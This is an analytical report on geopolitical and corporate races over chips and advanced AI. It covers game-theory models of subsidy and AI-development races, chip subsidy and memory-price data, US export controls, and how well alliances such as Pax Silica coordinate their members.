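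Now suppose that subsidising alone brings only 9, perhaps because the extra factories lose money. If A expects B to hold back, A prefers to hold back too and get 10. If A expects B to subsidise, A still prefers to subsidise. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is a race. With these numbers, a bloc does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back.

The two cases call for different agreements. In the first, each bloc gains 2 by breaking its promise, so the agreement needs a penalty larger than 2 or a credible threat of retaliation. If the blocs face the same choice every year and one breach would end restraint for good, each will keep its promise as long as it values next year's result at least 40% as much as this year's. In the second case, neither bloc wants to cheat on a partner that is holding back, so they need only assurance, such as published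 budgets that let each check what the other is spending.

Rivalry can turn the second case back into the first. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a government that judges its security by subtracting some fraction of its rival's capability from its own. If both blocs in the game with the 9 judge their results this way, subsidising becomes the better choice again once each counts a point for its rival as a loss of more than a quarter of a point. At half a point, for instance, mutual restraint is worth 5 to each bloc, while subsidising when the other does not is worth 6. An agreement that works between trading partners could therefore fail between military rivals, even if their factories were the same.

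The real payoffs from subsidising are unknown, and they may not form a prisoner's dilemma. In the 2024 trade model *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policies in the Global Economy*, every bloc does better when all subsidise than when none does. If the real payoffs are similar, governments have no reason to regret subsidising.

### Models of a race to build AI

Unlike a race to build factories, a race to build AI could end in a catastrophe that would hurt the winner as well as the loser. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, based on surveys of researchers, and no risk from pausing. The result depends mainly on how bad each state thinks losing control of AI would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely.

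In Roussel and colleagues' model, a race is the only stable outcome if the states are evenly matched and fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe. They call this case "Preemption", and it includes the prisoner's dilemma. If the states fear a catastrophe more, they can reach "Trust", where both prefer a joint pause but neither wants to pause alone. If they fear it even more, both pause without an agreement. In a fourth possible case, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

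The model treats each state as a single decision-maker and does not cover how either would verify a pause. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Their affiliation does not affect the mathematics, but it is a reason to look closely at the 15% risk figure, since a lower risk would make a pause less attractive.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and when the most capable AI gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, the companies race. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable. If the risk is high, racing is no longer stable and the companies can restrain themselves.

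Suppose profits grow by 20% a year for both companies when they race, and safety advances half as fast as the companies can. If the risk of disaster is constant once they get ahead of safety, both would earn more by keeping pace with safety whenever that risk exceeds 10% a year. Whether they would hold back also depends on what each could gain by racing alone. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

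*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows that a fast race can happen without governments. Three companies compete over the final stretch of development, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, this stretch takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. If only one company slows to the coordinated pace, the others slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less.

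These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, then sets the strength of competition so that the companies race at the assumed speed. If the final stretch lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of competition would reproduce that speed. The finding on audits is more useful. In Gan's model, audits can lower the risk but do not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from arriving early. This finding applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed.

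Models of two states usually leave out companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, treats the United States and China as two identical players and lists the absence of private firms and smaller countries among its limitations. Gan's model, by contrast, does not include states. None of these models can therefore estimate how much a national programme adds to a race already under way between companies.

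*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, June 2026) presents a model of national programmes as a diagram of causes and effects. In the model, growing use of AI creates shortages of chips, electricity, water and skilled workers. Governments invest to fill the gaps, the new capacity arrives after a delay, and use grows again. In another loop, a government that feels threatened by a rival's growing AI power may invest more or try to damage the rival's resources.

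The diagram has no numbers yet, and whether the loop becomes a race depends on how strongly each bloc responds to the other. Suppose one bloc spends an extra $10 billion and each then responds to the other's latest increase. If every response is half as large as the increase before it, the increases shrink towards zero and total about $20 billion across both blocs. If every response is 10% larger, the increases keep growing until money or electricity runs out. Clancy and Naugle plan a simulation that could explore such differences.

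They also assume that AI will become an instrument of national power and lead to strategic competition, and from this they conclude only that an arms race "might" follow. Their best real example is Iran's attack on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. The attack shows that data centres can become targets in a conflict, but not that national AI programmes cause one another to grow.

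### Whether governments copy one another's subsidies

The main chip programmes followed one another closely:

| Date | Programme | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | China's national chip fund, first phase | 138.7 billion yuan |
| 2019 | China's fund, second phase | 204.1 billion yuan |
| August 2022 | US CHIPS and Science Act | Includes a 25% subsidy for new factories |
| September 2023 | EU Chips Act | €43 billion of public and private money |
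| May 2024 | China's fund, third phase | 344 billion yuan |

This order fits a race that China started, but the dates of the laws can be misleading. The European Commission proposed its first Chips Act in February 2022, six months before the American law passed. Both followed the pandemic chip shortages, which gave every government a reason to want more factories.

Broader data show more imitation. In *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition*, Martín Espejo (2026) counts measures that favour domestic firms, mostly subsidies, in China, the EU and the United States. The number rose from about 1,100 a year before 2020 to almost 1,900 a year in 2022–2024. Between 2009 and 2016, a third to two-thirds of subsidies came within 12 months of a rival's subsidy for the same product. After 2020, the share was often 60% to 80%.

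A rise like this can happen even if governments do not react to each other. Suppose they subsidise the same products at random times, often enough that half of all subsidies follow a rival's within a year. If each government then grants 70% more subsidies, still at random times, that share rises to about 70%. Martín Espejo's figures therefore fit either a race or a general increase in subsidies.

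*Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from more than 34,000 measures worldwide. It accounts for other influences, such as each country's existing strengths and its imports from geopolitically distant countries. Before 2020, governments were less likely to support a product if other countries supported it. Afterwards they were more likely to, which the researchers interpret as tit-for-tat. But a worldwide shortage of particular products could produce the same result. The data also end in 2023 and count measures instead of money, so a huge chip subsidy counts the same as a small one.

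Some of the factories promised in this competition have not been built. Intel cancelled a €4.6 billion assembly plant in Poland as well as the German plant. *Subsidising the Chokepoint* (Martín Espejo, 2026) reports that Intel also postponed its Ohio factories from 2025 to 2030 or 2031, despite $7.86 billion in American grants. Governments can match a rival's budget much faster than they can create customers, suppliers and trained engineers.

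### Who is buying the scarce chips and memory

Memory prices rose sharply in 2026. Companies that make DRAM, the working memory of computers, moved production towards memory for servers and the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, which left less for other buyers. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that third-quarter DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%, so the average price must have risen to about four and a half times what it was a year before.

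Price rises slowed towards the end of the year. The research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 55–60% in the first quarter (Evertiq, *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026*, 2026) and by 10–15% in the fourth (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). But the shortage has not eased. Industry sources expect supply from the leading manufacturers to fall by 30–50% for two to three quarters (Han, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, 2026).

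Large cloud companies are paying for much of this. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that their investment will rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it will rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. For every $100 they invested in 2025, the companies would invest $198 in 2026, including $93 for memory, and $297 in 2027, including $202 for memory. Spending on everything else would fall from $105 to $95. Much of the apparent construction boom would then be companies paying more for memory.

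Nvidia's accounts are the best available indication of how much governments contribute. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre products, or 56%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Smaller cloud companies, industry and other organisations bought the rest. For the financial year that ended in January 2026, IANS's *AI infra race reshapes nations* reports that "sovereign AI" brought in just over $30 billion of $194 billion, or about 15%. Customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain drove the growth in sovereign AI sales.

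Sovereign demand is growing faster than other demand. In November, Nvidia reported that its revenue from sovereign customers had more than tripled in a year, while its total data-centre revenue had slightly more than doubled, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*. If the sovereign share had been 15% a year earlier, it would now be just over a fifth. The governments' own share is probably smaller, because private companies that build national data centres may count as sovereign customers.

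A single company can outspend a national programme. Amazon's cloud business plans to acquire another two million Nvidia chips, according to ITPro's *'Now, compute is revenue'*. That is four times the number the EU originally planned for five AI gigafactories. Nvidia is also securing its own supplies far in advance. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and Tom's Hardware attributes the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. Companies are the main participants in what looks like a race for scarce parts.

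Governments can still make the shortage worse. When factories cannot increase output, each extra chip a government buys leaves one fewer for other customers. Export controls mostly change which customers go without chips. After the new American rules in November, Nvidia expected strong sales because demand far exceeded supply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*.

### Whether American controls slowed Chinese chip production

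In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Supporters argue that the controls keep Chinese factories behind. Critics argue that they forced China to build its own industry faster than it otherwise would have. Both effects are plausible, because the controls deny Chinese factories machines they need but also remove foreign competitors from their home market.

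China's chip fund began eight years before these controls, so they did not create the wish for self-reliance, though they may have strengthened it. The fund's second phase was 47% larger than its first. If the third had grown by the same percentage, it would have been about 300 billion yuan instead of 344 billion. This crude comparison leaves only about 44 billion yuan that could be attributed to the controls. The second phase is an imperfect baseline, because Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, the same year. The fund's size also leaves out local subsidies and the rule that state-funded data centres must use Chinese chips.

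There is stronger evidence that a lack of foreign technology slows a chip industry. Goldberg and colleagues find that China's subsidies were not unusually large for the size of its market. They argue that China struggled to reach the most advanced level because it had less access to foreign technology than South Korea and Taiwan, which are American allies. Their comparison covers several decades and does not test the effect of the 2022 controls, but it fits what has happened since, as SMIC has had to make advanced chips without the best lithography machines.

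American controls, however, probably helped Huawei win customers. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips had a reason to try Huawei's, and their orders paid for improvements. But the controls are not the only reason for those orders. According to IANS, Nvidia said in February 2026 that Washington had approved small sales of its H200 chip to Chinese customers, but that the company did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports. If Beijing blocks sales that Washington has approved, China's own policy is protecting Huawei.

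The two sides could also be right at different times. Suppose Chinese factories would make 400,000 AI chips a year without controls, growing by 20% a year. With controls, they start at 200,000 but grow by 50% a year because they have more customers and state support. Their annual output would still be slightly lower with controls after three years (675,000 chips against 691,000), but higher after four (about 1 million against 830,000). Huawei plans to roughly double its output in 2026, but that doesn't show how fast it would have grown without the controls. Even if China ended up making more chips, it could still have less computing power if the extra output did not make up for the foreign chips it lost.

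### Cheaper chips and companies that would race anyway

Many economists are less worried about subsidy races than politicians are. When one country subsidises chips, buyers elsewhere usually pay less, and its own taxpayers bear most of the cost. *Industrial Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors* suggests that this is one reason the World Trade Organization has no clear rules on such subsidies. Goldberg (2025), in *Industrial Policy in Chips*, uses Taiwanese and Chinese prices for an older type of wafer to illustrate how later entrants can start at a low price by learning from earlier producers. Subsidies could also explain some of the low prices.

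This argument is particularly convincing for memory, because it is expensive and few companies make it. If a government paid for another memory factory, even if only to match a rival, it would help buyers in every country the manufacturer could sell to. However, cheaper memory would also make it cheaper to train more capable AI, so the same subsidy could ease the race for scarce chips while speeding up the race to build advanced AI.

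The contrary view also holds that companies would race even without national programmes. Gan's model shows how this could happen, and the size of private orders makes it believable. OpenAI's complaint that its pause in September 2026 put it at a disadvantage also illustrates the pressure to keep up. National programmes may still speed up the race by providing land, electricity and customers, or by leading politicians to believe that safety rules would help a foreign rival.

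If companies are the main cause of races, governments would achieve little by cutting their own AI budgets. They would have to set rules for companies, preferably jointly with other governments, as the proposed treaties on computing power would require.

### What would separate the explanations

A large subsidy cut would be the best test of whether governments are racing to build chip factories. If the United States reduced its support for chip factories in 2027, governments that subsidise mainly to keep up with it should cut theirs too. Governments that subsidise to insure themselves against shortages should keep spending, or spend more because they could expect fewer American chips. Researchers could also compare products that suffered the same shortage when a rival had subsidised only some of them. If governments gave extra support to the products their rival had subsidised, that would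 be much better evidence of a race than the order in which countries passed their subsidy laws.

Nvidia and its competitors could report how much of their chips and memory governments pay for directly, how much goes to companies with state funding, and how much is purely private, along with the dates of orders. If one government's orders jumped just after a rival announced a large purchase, with no change in domestic demand, that would suggest that governments were buying out of fear of being left behind.

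Evidence on the AI race would have to come from developers' decisions. Researchers could check whether companies shorten safety testing after a domestic competitor releases a model, after a foreign government announces a programme, or after both. They could also study how rivals respond when one company slows down and lets outsiders confirm it. If the rivals slow down too, assurance that others are doing the same may be enough to restrain companies, but if they use the pause to overtake it, an agreement would need penalties.

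Testing the disputed claim that American controls hastened Chinese chip production requires a comparison within China's chip industry. Researchers could compare Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory, which the controls cover, with production of ordinary memory that Chinese factories can make with unrestricted machines. If the controls hastened production, output and quality should improve faster for high-bandwidth memory than earlier trends would suggest, and faster than for ordinary memory. The comparison would have to allow for state subsidies and for soaring memory prices, which give every manufacturer a reason to expand.

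## Do voluntary alliances coordinate their members?

Allied governments could avoid many subsidy races and conflicting export rules by planning together. Between 2021 and 2025, the United States helped set up five groups that dealt with chips, the latest being Pax Silica. The first four mostly exchanged information. The Netherlands and Japan changed their export rules to match American ones, but they did this outside the groups and under pressure from Washington.

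### Why allies pay too little for shared security

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, explained why allies contribute too little even when they face the same enemy. Security is a public good because if one ally deters an attack, the others are safer too, whether or not they paid. Each ally therefore compares the full cost of its contribution with only its own share of the benefit.

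Suppose two allies can build up a reserve of gallium in blocks that cost $100 million each. The reserve makes it less tempting for China to stop exports, which protects both allies regardless of who paid. One ally has twice as much industry to protect, so each block is worth twice as much to it:

| Block | Worth to the larger ally | Worth to the smaller ally | Worth to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $240 million | $120 million | $360 million |
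| Second | $180 million | $90 million | $270 million |
| Third | $120 million | $60 million | $180 million |
| Fourth | $80 million | $40 million | $120 million |

Without an alliance, the larger country would buy three blocks and the smaller one would buy one. As allies they share the reserve, so the larger still buys three but the smaller buys none, because a fourth block is worth only $40 million to it. The smaller ally gets $270 million of protection for free. Neither buys the fourth block, although together they would gain $20 million from it. If they agreed to split the cost of every block two to one, the larger ally would pay $67 million for the fourth and the smaller one $33 million, and both would want it.

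Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on the 1964 defence budgets of 14 NATO members. The seven largest economies spent an average of 5.9% of their national product on defence, and the seven smallest spent 4.3%. The size of a member's economy and the share it spent on defence had a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean that the share always rose with size. Portugal was the main exception, spending 7.7% despite having the second-smallest economy. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so a large part of this spending served a national aim that its allies did not share.

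Chip policy also mixes shared and national benefits. A gallium refinery outside China makes Chinese threats less effective against every buyer, while the host country keeps most of the jobs, taxes and legal control from a chip factory. Allies therefore have reason to compete for factories and underfund refineries and reserves. EU governments already compete in this way, according to the Elcano Royal Institute.

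A chip alliance differs from NATO in two important ways. First, a government can refuse to sell chips to an ally that has not contributed, so an alliance could encourage small members to contribute by offering them priority in a shortage. Second, a small member can bear an unusually large cost. If the Netherlands blocks a Dutch company from selling a machine to China, every ally benefits from slower Chinese chipmaking, but only that company loses the sale.

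### Early warnings, subsidy figures and tariff cuts

The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan formed the Chip 4 group in September 2022. Its first formal meeting, in February 2023, was a one-hour video call about an early-warning system for shortages. A Taiwanese official told the Taipei Times (2023) that the call did not touch on export controls or relations with China, although Washington had introduced sweeping controls four months earlier. China was the largest trading partner of all three Asian members, which gave them good reason to avoid the subject. By November, according to The Diplomat (2023), the group had met only sporadically and had no visible structure.

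The US-EU Trade and Technology Council did more to coordinate its members. According to the Congressional Research Service, it held six ministerial meetings between 2021 and 2024 and set up two arrangements for chips. Under the first, officials warned each other of possible supply disruptions. They used it after China restricted gallium and germanium exports in 2023, and agreed to work more closely on finding other sources. Under the second, they exchanged information about their subsidies. The two sides said in USTR's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) that they intended to extend both arrangements for three years.

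After the council's fourth meeting, the two sides had a mechanism for exchanging information, which IEU Monitoring too generously described as one "to prevent subsidy races". Neither side gave up its right to outbid the other, and the European Commission could not provide a full account of European subsidies because it did not have one, as its auditors later found.

The two sides also had different aims. *Chip Diplomacy*, a survey of chip partnerships by the European think tank interface, found that the Commission concentrated on research, crisis preparation and openness about subsidies, while a key American aim was to move production away from China. According to the German Marshall Fund (2024), Europeans disliked the strict controls that Washington imposed unilaterally, partly because European industry was more exposed to China.

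The council last met in April 2024. A year later, *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, from the Polish research institute PISM, said the new American administration would probably ignore the council rather than abolish it. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy* described the council as a valuable link between officials but found that it had produced few groundbreaking results.

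The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs a wider network on semiconductors with about 50 members. The U.S. Department of State, which helps pay for it, reports that the network has developed a database of the industry's main characteristics. The G7 set up a contact group in 2024 to exchange information. Better data can help a government spot a shortage, but neither group can make a member share its chips or cancel a subsidy.

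An older forum has achieved something more concrete, even though it includes China. Chip industry associations meet in the World Semiconductor Council, and their governments hold parallel talks. China joined both in 2006. That year the six members of the government group agreed to abolish tariffs on chips packaged together, according to WITA's *International Cooperation in the Semiconductor Sector* (2022). The industry council was still meeting in June 2026, according to its *WSC Joint Statement* (2026). A tariff cut is easier to agree on than a limit on subsidies, because exporters in every member country gain and compliance can be checked in customs records.

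The EU's first Chips Act illustrates what law and joint money can add. Its five pilot lines cost €3.7 billion, of which the EU paid €1.83 billion and national governments €1.86 billion, according to a European Commission evaluation. This is close to the cost-sharing that Olson and Zeckhauser recommended, since a government pays only about half the cost of a facility that other countries can also use. The act had no comparable joint budget for large commercial factories, and national governments continued to compete for them. In a survey for the evaluation, 21 of 24 national authorities agreed that chip investment and manufacturing needed coordination at EU level.

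| Arrangement | Binding rules | Shared data | Joint money | Main result for chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 4 | No | Discussed | No | Occasional meetings |
| US-EU council | No | Warnings and subsidies | No | Monitoring of gallium and germanium |
| OECD network | No | Database | American grant for the network | Better information |
| G7 contact group | No | Exchange of information | No | Regular contact |
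| Dutch and Japanese controls | National laws | Little made public | No | Fewer advanced machines for China |
| EU Chips Act | EU law | Incomplete | Yes | Shared pilot lines |
| Pax Silica | No | Planned for shipments | Planned | Common definitions and one industrial site under discussion |

### How the Netherlands and Japan came to follow American controls

The American equipment controls of October 2022 would have achieved much less if Chinese factories could have bought similar machines from ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron in Japan. By early 2023 the United States had reached an agreement with the Dutch and Japanese governments. Japan's new licensing rules took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September. The three governments published no treaty, but companies that break the national rules face penalties.

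The clearest case of coordination among allies was also one of the least voluntary. The Dutch and Japanese governments had their own security concerns, but they also knew that Washington could act without them. The Elcano Royal Institute explains that a US rule can stop foreign companies from selling goods to China if the goods were made with even a small amount of American technology. It adds that South Korean chipmakers limited both memory sales and upgrades to their Chinese plants after direct American pressure.

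Chinese buyers took advantage of the time spent negotiating. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. ASML said it was filling old orders, so the rise was not all a rush to beat the new rules, but the machines were just as useful to Chinese factories whenever they were ordered.

China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so the Dutch have a lot to lose from further export controls. In spring 2026 they were still refusing to sign the Pax Silica Declaration despite repeated American invitations, according to the Atlantic Council. When the government prepared to sign in June, some Dutch officials and industry representatives worried that new restrictions would make ASML less competitive, although the Declaration does not require any.

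The Dutch delay fits another part of the alliance theory. Olson and Zeckhauser argued that a large country cannot credibly threaten to exclude a small one whose help it needs. Pax Silica would have been much weaker without the only maker of EUV machines, so the Netherlands risked little by taking six months to decide.

### Pax Silica's results after nearly a year

Pax Silica has grown faster than any earlier chip group, and ten of its members have agreed on what they want to protect, a subject that Chip 4 avoided. But the alliance has no binding rules and still only plans to collect shipment data. The Elcano Royal Institute considers the Declaration mainly a political signal, because it introduced no new chip policies and much of the cooperation it describes was already under way.

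Members are more interested in investing together than those of the earlier groups were. According to the Atlantic Council, at least three have committed funding through their state investment funds. The United States plans to contribute only $250 million. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts for a public good, where the largest member should pay the most. This is probably because the other investors expect something for themselves, such as profits or easier access to American chips.

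Joining does not yet seem to give members much better access. The Elcano Royal Institute expected the United States to favour allies over ordinary customers in a crisis. Yet Britain, a founding member, had no special protection in June 2026, when the American order on Anthropic's models cut off foreign users everywhere. Singapore, another founder, now needs licences for advanced chips on much the same terms as non-members Malaysia and Thailand.

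Signatories can get "concierge" help to buy American AI products. But the Atlantic Council notes that foreign companies appeared ineligible to join the groups that sell complete AI packages under the American export program. If so, a South Korean or Japanese company could supply parts for a package but have no say in how the group sells it. That would make the program less attractive to the countries that contribute most to the hardware.

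The members have at least given themselves a deadline of about mid-May 2027. In San Francisco in November 2026, they reviewed existing projects and discussed what five proposed working groups could deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from WAM, the UAE's state news agency.

### Whose law would apply in the Philippine zone

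The planned industrial zone at New Clark City has already caused a dispute between two members. On May 18, 2026, Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency that manages the land, said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. He said the Philippine government had refused and the project would remain under Philippine jurisdiction.

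A week later Helberg, who leads Pax Silica for the United States, denied that Washington had sought diplomatic immunity. Helberg said people had taken earlier remarks out of context and the United States wanted to give investors legal certainty. A State Department spokesperson later declined to directly address the difference between the two accounts.

The denial concerned immunity but left unclear whether Washington had asked for American law to govern the zone. The two governments could still reconcile their aims. For example, a host country can allow foreign arbitration of commercial disputes, which investors often want, while keeping its own criminal, labour and environmental law. Neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor the San Francisco text sets out how members should settle such questions, so the Philippines has to negotiate alone with a much larger partner.

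Philippine officials forecast at a Senate hearing in August that the zone would bring about 200,000 direct jobs and $70 billion of investment over ten years, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The investment figure is 280 times the planned American contribution to the investment consortium and depends on companies that have not yet committed. Farmers' groups oppose the loss of agricultural land, and left-wing politicians object to special legal treatment for foreigners. Other members would gain a new source of refined minerals without these local drawbacks, so a plan to compensate people in the area might help the project more than another joint declaration.

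### Gulf investment in exchange for American chips

The Atlantic Council writes that the UAE, Singapore and India objected to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 because its middle tier would have kept them behind the leading countries. The UAE had more to bargain with than most countries in that tier. It could offer cheap energy and large state investment funds, and the Elcano Royal Institute reports that it had taken clear steps to separate its technology sector from China's. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the UAE and the United States had a preliminary agreement for the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

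In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each. The UAE signed the Pax Silica Declaration two months later, and Saudi Arabia still has not. Their equal treatment suggests that money and security promises mattered more than membership.

The UAE's licence exemption of July 2026 was a similar exchange, in which the UAE repeated its promise to invest in American AI infrastructure. An approved Emirati company may gain a lead of months over a competitor in Singapore, even though both countries belong to the same alliance.

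Olson and Zeckhauser would probably not have called this an alliance, because they pointed out that a simple exchange of private benefits would be just as useful between enemies. The UAE's investments may still help other members if the money pays for refineries or power stations that everyone can use. But separate deals for scarce chips encourage members to outbid one another.

### Members that also work with Beijing

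Kazakhstan has signed up to both Pax Silica and China's WAICO. Other members have kept separate contacts with Beijing. Days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to hold talks with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, spoke of working with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing, according to an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

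Some lists of WAICO members also include Singapore, but there is no good evidence that it joined. The Standard discusses Singapore's efforts to work with both American and Chinese AI systems, but gives only Kazakhstan as an example of a state in both organisations. China has not named WAICO's 38th founding member, so Singapore may have joined late, but the unnamed member could also be another state.

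The Standard argues that such contacts show the limits of Washington's bloc. A member with close ties to both sides may hesitate to enforce controls that would anger China, and the United States may hesitate to share secrets with it. Kazakhstan's choice could also mean that its government sees little downside to signing two agreements that are non-binding or require little of it.

The opposite view is that overlapping membership keeps the two systems connected. Officials who talk to both sides can warn of accidents, compare safety tests and keep technical standards from diverging. Washington is trying to do some of this itself. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in September American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for serious AI incidents, although it was not yet working in November. The United States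 would be inconsistent if it treated Australia's safety talks as disloyal while holding its own.

Members also cannot stop trading with China soon. The Standard cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%. An alliance that required members to cut ties with China would probably lose the mineral producers it most needs.

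Whether overlap is a weakness depends on what the members do together. It does little harm when they build refineries, since Kazakhstan can sell minerals to both sides. It is useful for safety warnings, which have to reach China to be of much value. It is a serious problem when they share intelligence or restrict technology, because one unreliable member can undo the work of the rest. Pax Silica can therefore keep a broad membership for investment, but export controls would require a smaller group with enforceable rules.

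### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

The working groups' results in May 2027 will be an early test. A useful result would be a list of technologies and ports that every participant agrees to protect, precise enough for a customs officer to apply. If the groups produce only more principles, the San Francisco definitions will have had little effect.

The best evidence that an alliance coordinates its members' spending would be a refinery under construction that no member had planned before December 2025, with buyers in at least two member countries and a public record of who paid for it. An alliance that has overcome the problem in the gallium example would also have a formula for sharing the cost of reserves. The next Chinese restriction on a mineral would show whether members share their stocks or bid against one another.

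Chip licences offer a fairly clean way to test whether belonging to Pax Silica brings benefits. The American rule of November 2026 singled out five countries for new licence requirements, and only one of them, Singapore, is a member. If similar companies get their licences sooner in Singapore than in the other four, membership may help. Researchers would have to compare orders of similar size and allow for differences in smuggling risk. They could also check whether Washington extends the UAE's terms to other members or only to those that promise large investments.

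The next change in American export controls on chipmaking equipment will test whether allies coordinate at their own expense. The Netherlands took about 11 months to follow the American rules of October 2022. Cooperation will have improved if the Dutch and Japanese governments help write the next rules and introduce them on the same day as Washington, but little will have changed if Washington announces them alone and then threatens Dutch and Japanese companies.

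In the Philippines, the two governments could publish the zone's legal terms, and companies could start signing leases. Investment of around $7 billion a year would match the forecast made to the Senate. Australia's talks with Beijing would support the case for overlapping ties if they led to an incident hotline or a shared safety test, especially one that American officials also used.
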